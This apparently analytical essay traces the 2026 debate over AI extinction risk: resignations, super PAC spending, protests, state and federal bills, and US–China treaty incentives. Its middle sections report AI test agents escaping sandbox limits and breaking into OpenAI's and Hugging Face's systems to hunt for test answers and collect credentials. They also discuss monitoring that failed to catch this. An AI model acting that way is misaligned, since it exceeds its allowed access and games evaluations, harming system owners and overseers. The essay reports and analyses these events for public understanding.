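Hinton left Google in May. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). AI's progress had changed his mind, so his departure is better evidence of how advances in capabilities change opinion than of how warnings do. The extinction statement followed at the end of the month. Unlike the pause letter, it included no call to stop anything, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

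Britain called its summit that November the AI Safety Summit. France called the third in the series, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration.

AI had improved a great deal in the 20 months between the extinction statement and the Paris summit, yet governments were talking less about extinction, and polls showed that Americans feared it less. This lull counts against the simple theory that the debate intensifies as AI improves. It doesn't show that officials had examined the danger and found it small, since a new American administration had taken office three weeks before the summit and governments were competing for investment in AI.

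### The break-in of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a deal in which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown. Several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year, and would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said the proposal was worth making even if the audience was "probably not going to listen". The proposal came twelve days before OpenAI disclosed the month's main incident, so it was not a response to it.

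OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of a test of how well its models could hack. The agents in the test were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They got round both restrictions and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Most already had the right answer but reasoned, wrongly, that the grader would want more, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part.

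An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the intrusion the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

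OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. It also paused some of the training of its next models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot", a term its critics had used for years.

Even so, the incident may not have been the main reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's own rules required it to pause development at that level. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI's account of the incident presented them as a response to both the incident and the evidence about Astra.

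If the Critical threshold caused the pause, a rule written in advance did what people hope a shock will do, without anyone having to change their mind about extinction. Such rules work only while companies keep them. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

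*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition by employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. As with the extinction statement, senior people from rival companies signed it, and it didn't ask any of them to stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, as saying that the signers he knew "don't want a pause".

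The statement doesn't mention the break-in. It warns that AI research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The break-in may have prompted some people to sign, but the idea predates it, since Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace this research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Like a fire alarm, the statement could matter by creating common knowledge, even if it only revealed what the signers already believed.

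### The resignation of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

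The replies varied. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), didn't know his probability of literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control permanently *if* someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and thought that most people could then die. Someone who considers that condition unlikely could accept Christiano's statement and reject Hubinger's number.

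These opinions were familiar to anyone who followed the subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton had already estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Amodei had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The size of the audience was new. Coxon's announcement passed 150 million views within two days, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in 48 hours.

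### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon and Hubinger see the summer's break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some began to gather passwords and access that were useful to the group but not to their own task. This resembles what instrumental convergence predicts. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe a model copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. In 2023, sceptics said they would worry if models were found to have those abilities and could also acquire resources. They can consistently say that July's events didn't meet their test.

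Other people can cite the incident as proof that defenders catch such failures. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI later found that running the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its monitoring system would also have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to these tests. The alert that exposed the agents came 68 days after their first message to one another. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that people can catch such failures than that companies will do so.

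Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less optimistic about old methods because they were not built for thousands of agents working together without rest. Neither view settles whether a future system could defeat its makers, but engineers can work on these security problems whatever they think about extinction.

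In his October Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He finds it odd that a junior researcher repeating old claims could start a panic, and complains that reporters assumed the people who make AI must know best. In his view, companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

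Coxon replied to the charge of marketing that he had left two months before receiving any equity, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That weakens the simpler accusation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), at least as an account of Coxon's motives, though a warning can advertise a product without its author meaning it to. His reply doesn't answer Ball, who grants that the insiders are sincere. Ball is right that training language models doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But the idea of dangerous machines is older than these companies, as his mention of Bostrom's 2014 book suggests, and OpenAI didn't choose to publicize the July break-in, since the victim reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

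The same events also gave some people a reason to hurry. On the day Coxon resigned, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. When OpenAI first disclosed the July incident, it argued that models with strong hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, signed an OpenAI letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence. These reactions are close to what Yudkowsky and Soares feared, though stronger defences could reduce the harm from both rogue agents and human hackers.

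### Who changed position

| Who | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran some internal tests without its usual monitoring | Required monitoring for tests of its most capable models that use tools | Practice |
| Anthropic | In July, blamed break-ins by its models mainly on faulty test set-ups | In September, after finding a fourth, also blamed the models' reckless reasoning | Explanation |
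| Cal Newport, computer scientist | Was trying to stay out of arguments about AI hype | Called for action against the companies, still doubting extinction | Policy |
| Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Believed in open, collaborative work on safety | Said the incident proved this | Nothing |
| Hinton | Put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% | Called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" | Nothing |

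The break-ins had the clearest effect on the organisations that had to deal with them. OpenAI accepted costs and delays, and Anthropic revised its explanation after another case turned up. Both changes concerned present systems, where new evidence could be directly relevant.

Newport's reaction suggests how people who disagree on the facts could still form an alliance. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he attributes the danger to one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop developing such agents with little loss of revenue. He doesn't believe the agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he was appalled that people who do believe it keep building them. He endorsed a boycott as "a good start" and asked whether Congress should be next.

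A few people reported changing their forecasts. In *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), a blogger who had earlier agreed with most points of view on AI cites the July incident as a reason for rethinking what will probably happen and when. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an effective altruism forum contributor who already wanted outside regulation describes becoming much more confident that companies can't regulate themselves. People whose opinions stayed the same had less reason to write an essay, so these cases can't show how common such changes were.

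Coxon's resignation mostly drew more attention to the debate. Millions of people learned from it what many AI researchers think, but it included no new experiment or incident. Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", though that didn't commit him to any law. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for safeguards, promised a bill to pause AI development. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, described the reaction as hysteria, and a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

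Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong that a more serious escape wouldn't be news. The evidence better supports their claim that a shock works best on people who are already prepared, since Sanders had a position ready and OpenAI had a rule about when to pause. The AI Futures Project had also prepared a plan, but neither the July incident nor the resignation led any government to adopt the 2040 date.

### Too many causes at once

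Even the changes that did happen are hard to credit to one event. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* and other reports place all of the following in a single week of September:

- On Thursday the 3rd, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of AGI.
- On Sunday the 6th, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.
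- On Tuesday the 8th, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Coxon resigned the same day.
- On Wednesday the 9th, Christiano joined OpenAI's board, and Hinton discussed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC.

Someone who became more worried that week could have been reacting to any of these events, and the September polls came after all of them. The events also influenced one another. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like the July break-in had helped spur him to speak out, so part of the apparent effect of his resignation may be a delayed effect of the break-in.

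Sharma left the same company in February with a similar warning, but reached perhaps a hundredth of the audience. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also lists four people with past or present roles in OpenAI's safety or ethics work who had recently left. None of their departures had a comparable effect, so a resignation alone evidently isn't enough. Circumstances were different by September, when Coxon had the public support of a senior colleague, the break-in had happened, and models were stronger. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against new data centres around the time Sharma left, which gave later warnings an angrier audience. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, similarly describes Coxon's resignation as landing in a "powder keg".

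Lichtenberg's other explanation is an information cascade, in which people reasonably copy one another until their agreement means little. Suppose each person has a private clue about whether AI is dangerous that is right two times out of three. If the first two people follow their clues and both say "dangerous", a third person whose own clue points to "safe" has two clues against one, and should also say "dangerous". Everyone after that should say the same, whatever their own clues, so a million people in agreement would provide no more evidence than the first two did.

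A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who shared Coxon's post is almost no evidence of whether he was right. The replies from other researchers are better evidence, because many of those researchers had formed their opinions long before he posted. But they work in the same few companies and read much of the same research, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be.

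## Money, movements and governments

Press attention to a break-in or a resignation usually fades, but organisations with money and staff can keep an argument going. They may do so for reasons that have little to do with whether the evidence is getting stronger.

### Interests that outlast the evidence

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, asked whether companies could use doubt about superintelligence as tobacco firms had used doubt about the dangers of smoking. A company would only have to persuade politicians that experts disagree, which it could do by funding and publicising sceptics. Baum thought this would work well for superintelligence, because the subject is so uncertain and there are already plenty of sceptics. But he judged that the scepticism of 2018 was mostly honest, and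 his warning was about what companies might do.

The more money depends on a decision, the more it pays to keep fighting over it. In *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Curi (2026) puts the cost of the AI construction boom at $10 trillion. Suppose a new law would cost the industry a thousandth of that, or $10 billion. A $100 million campaign against the law would break even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

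Campaign groups have interests too. A group that warns about AI, or fights its regulation, has salaries to pay and donors who gave because the issue seemed urgent. Its leaders may be sincere, but they would lose their jobs if they announced that the problem was solved.

Some people join the dispute for reasons unrelated to AGI. Someone who fears losing their job, or worries about their child's conversations with a chatbot, may support the same restrictions as someone who fears extinction. Even if someone proved that people can control a superintelligence, those worried about jobs or chatbots would have no reason to stop campaigning.

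### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI regulation in the American midterm elections of November 2026. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

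Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. But Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that stressed safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups that wanted more freedom for the industry, like Leading the Future, had spent $22 million. Baum's comparison with tobacco fits this poorly, since cigarette makers had no rival in their own industry funding the campaign to regulate them.

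The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated from official filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

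After that the industry grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future made the biggest exception, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

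A super PAC can have an impressive win record without having influenced any election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White counted 74 wins in 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 wins in 18 competitive races. AI groups can build a similar record by supporting safe candidates.

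Losses can also be misleading. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or Public First, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than the candidates' positions on AI.

The spending may even have backfired. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes that industry-backed groups made AI a more visible issue for voters. Companies that spend money to settle the debate over regulation can draw more people into it.

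### What the results showed about AI as an issue

Voters were much clearer about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side in favour of limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 wins out of 47 for the year up to 13 November.

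These places are not a random sample of the country, because a question is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are organised. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on an ordinance allowing up to $50 billion in bonds for one project. Even so, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own community.

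It is less clear that AI decided how people voted for candidates. Brad Carson called the results an "AI earthquake", but he helps to lead Public First Action, the non-profit tied to the safety super PACs. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of its count were "AI boosters" on its own scale. To judge whether being a booster hurt candidates, we would also need to know the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

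Polls suggest that AI itself mattered little to how people voted. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. But data centres could have influenced people who said they were voting on the cost of living. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, by Newsweek's count, and much of their case was about electricity bills.

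Some politicians have linked the two subjects. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, after winning re-election, attacked technology executives who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that AI risks human extinction. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, won his primary partly by addressing fears about data centres. Common Dreams reports that after Coxon's resignation, Lawrence called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, and said that even a 5% chance of disaster was too great.

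This alliance could slow AI down without persuading anyone about superintelligence. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising to halt data centre construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Curi reports that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data centre capacity expected in 2028. The alliance could also break up easily. Republicans proposed a bill to stop households from paying for data centres' grid upgrades. It failed, but a similar law could satisfy many residents without addressing the risk of extinction.

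### Protest and violence

Groups that want to halt AI are still small, though they have grown. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful systems. A reporter for MIT Technology Review saw two or three protesters outside a 2023 talk in London by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a few dozen outside Google DeepMind's office in 2025, and a few hundred at a march in February 2026. The marchers had many different complaints about AI, so not all of them wanted a pause because of the risk of extinction.

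More than 100,000 people signed a 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute's 2023 letter, which asked only for a six-month pause, got about 30,000 signatures. This suggests that demands have become stronger and more popular, but the number of signatures also depends on publicity and on how long people can sign.

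A few people have gone further. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others followed outside Google DeepMind's in London. Stop AI, a civil disobedience group, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

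There have also been attacks on people's homes. Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The same month, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

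De Garis expected people to assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories. Individuals have carried out the attacks so far, and the main campaign groups reject violence. The attacks are too few to establish a trend, which would require counting threats and attacks over several years. But even a few attacks can affect the debate, because critics may hesitate to use strong language afterward and companies may treat peaceful protesters as a danger.

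### Accusations about motive

Each side has an explanation of why the other doesn't mean what it says. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders encouraged readers to look for such explanations. They divided participants in the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" who care about present harms, and "warriors" who talk about national security, and argued that the dispute is also a contest over power and resources.

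People concerned about AGI risk often accuse companies of playing it down for profit. The best evidence is about lobbying. Axios quotes Bores as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Bores is not neutral, since Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. OpenAI replies that it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require. The record fits Baum's prediction only in part, because the heads of the leading companies have said openly that AI might cause extinction. Some executives and investors are paying to prevent strict regulation, which they can oppose without denying the danger.

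The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate the danger, either to make their products sound powerful or to get rules that shut out rivals. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise in investment. Schneier and Sanders argued that the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg supported would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. But they also reported that large American companies asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose systems from its tightest rules, which would be odd if those companies wanted regulation to keep out rivals. Later laws also undermine the accusation. New York's, for example, applies only to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt. A company might still favour a particular rule because it already complies and a competitor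 doesn't.

Critics also say that safety groups serve their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action had more than $50 million in April and that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. The law doesn't require the group to name its other donors, though voters have good reason to want to know who they are. Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but such a donation can free the group's other money for that purpose.

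Donors can also give to people who already agree with them. A donor who fears extinction will look for researchers and campaigners who fear it too. To show that the money changed what a group says, a critic would need a case where the group changed its position after a donation or kept quiet about a donor's conduct. Anthropic's donations evidently haven't bought the whole movement's support, since some protesters held their hunger strike at its office.

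All three charges are reasons to check a claim more carefully, but none can show that the claim is false. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking kills, but the proof that it does came from studies of smokers.

### Present harms against extinction

People who all want AI to be safer make some of the most bitter accusations against each other. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes this as a quarrel between AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and AI safety, which deals mainly with existential risk. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had assumed the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

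Häggström found that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, though he had expected them from both ethics and safety. The AI critic Meredith Whittaker, for instance, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström admits that he mostly sympathizes with AI safety, and he chose the examples himself, so a systematic count is needed to test his impression.

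The quarrel is partly about whether attention to extinction takes attention away from problems such as bias. It does if the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, but both subjects can gain if stories about extinction make people care more about AI's dangers in general. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald that found attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after that spring's warnings about extinction, though other events could explain the rise. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign of distraction either.

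Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers but write that a civilisation is surely big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time. They complain that apocalyptic predictions could overwhelm the effort to create rules now. They support this partly by associating the predictions with unrelated views, such as Elon Musk's on who should have children, which have no bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence. Häggström does something similar when he suggests that ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction because their politics leads them to see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, though he labels this as speculation.

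Small acts, such as selective quotation, also spread distrust. Häggström accuses two critics of AI safety, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, of cutting short a quotation from Hinton. Hinton had said that he considered machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that bias and discrimination were already happening and that people had to deal with them urgently. By leaving out the second part, Gebru and Torres made Hinton sound as though he didn't care about present harms.

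A third group, the accelerators, fears that regulation will hold AI back, so any two of the three camps could unite against the other. The Munk debate put LeCun, from this third group, beside Mitchell, who stressed present harms. Torres groups safety researchers with the accelerators because both might welcome a superintelligence that people could control. Häggström wants the ethics and safety camps to unite against the accelerators. The 2026 coalition against data centres looks most like that alliance, and its members can vote together without agreeing on which harm matters more.

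### Closing the policy question first

Governments have begun to regulate AI without agreeing on how dangerous it is. In the United States, states have acted first, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

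Both sceptics and people concerned about AGI risk can accept these laws, because they mostly require companies to disclose information. They are also mild. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills that would go further, which Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they demand:

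- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

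A law of this kind could settle who has to prove what, a question that has made the debate harder to resolve by argument. If a company needs approval, it must convince the regulator that a model is safe enough. If the regulator can only block a model, it must find grounds for doing so. Companies would then know who bears the burden of proof, even if Bengio and the sceptics continued to disagree about who should.

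The factual dispute would still return each time the regulator judged a model. Somebody would have to decide what counts as dangerous, and the companies, their critics and the evaluators would argue about the same tests as before. A hearing would at least produce a decision by a deadline. The citizens' board in Cambridge worked this way, but it had months to consider a technology that changed little from week to week. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be October 2028 if Congress passed it in April 2027.

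None of the three bills is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), which improves the prospects for regulation. But President Trump, whose administration has largely resisted binding rules, can still veto a bill, and Leading the Future has just over $20 million left to spend. A later Congress could also repeal any bill that becomes law, so closure by procedure lasts only while the losers accept the result or can't reverse it.

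Regulators have also used powers they already had. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The legal question is whether the companies behaved unfairly or deceptively, which the FTC can answer without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

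The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, regulators would have less power over the research stage, which most worries people concerned about AGI risk, than over later stages.

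### Whether one country can slow down

The most common objection to stricter rules is that if the United States paused, China would carry on, so Americans would give up their lead and the world would be no safer. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

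The argument is weaker against modest rules. The European Union can impose conditions on foreign companies because they want to sell there, and a developer loses little of its lead by publishing a safety framework. A country that is ahead can also slow down without falling behind, as long as the delay is no longer than its lead.

For a real halt, the strength of the objection depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a government scores getting far ahead as 20 points, falling far behind as −50 and a catastrophe as −1,000. If both countries race, neither gets ahead, and if both slow down, there is no catastrophe. The table shows the average score a government can expect at two levels of risk.

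| What the countries do | Catastrophe risk of 1% if one races, 1.2% if both do | Catastrophe risk of 10% if one races, 12% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races | +10 | −80 |
| Only the other country races | −60 | −150 |
| Both race | −12 | −120 |

At the lower risk, a government does better by racing whatever the other government does, so it would want to break any agreement it could break in secret. At the higher risk, racing is still better if the other government races, but slowing down is better if the other slows down too. Two governments that both believed the risk was this high could keep an agreement willingly, provided that each could check on the other.

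The numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If a second racer raised the risk by more than five percentage points, for example, a government would do better to stop even if its rival didn't. But the example shows that rivalry is a reason to keep racing only if the risk is low, and becomes a reason to seek a treaty with inspections if the risk is high. The United States and China would first have to agree roughly on how dangerous AI is, so the factual dispute would come up again in the negotiations.

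Some signs suggest that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. The essay is evidence against the claim that China would never discuss the subject, though it doesn't commit the government to anything, and a state might also publish such an essay because it hoped its rival would slow down.

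Britain is trying to start with principles. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Few governments would object to the general aim, just as few respondents objected to an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's poll. They will find it harder to decide which systems count as under control and who may inspect them.

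The Montreal Protocol showed that governments can agree on a treaty without fully agreeing on the facts. But they were limiting chemicals that industry expected to replace, and none of them feared that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by continuing to use them. Enforcing an AI treaty would require closer inspection. Copied programs are hard to find, but inspectors can find the enormous data centres that companies need to train the most capable models. This approach would stop working if better algorithms let developers train such models on much smaller machines.
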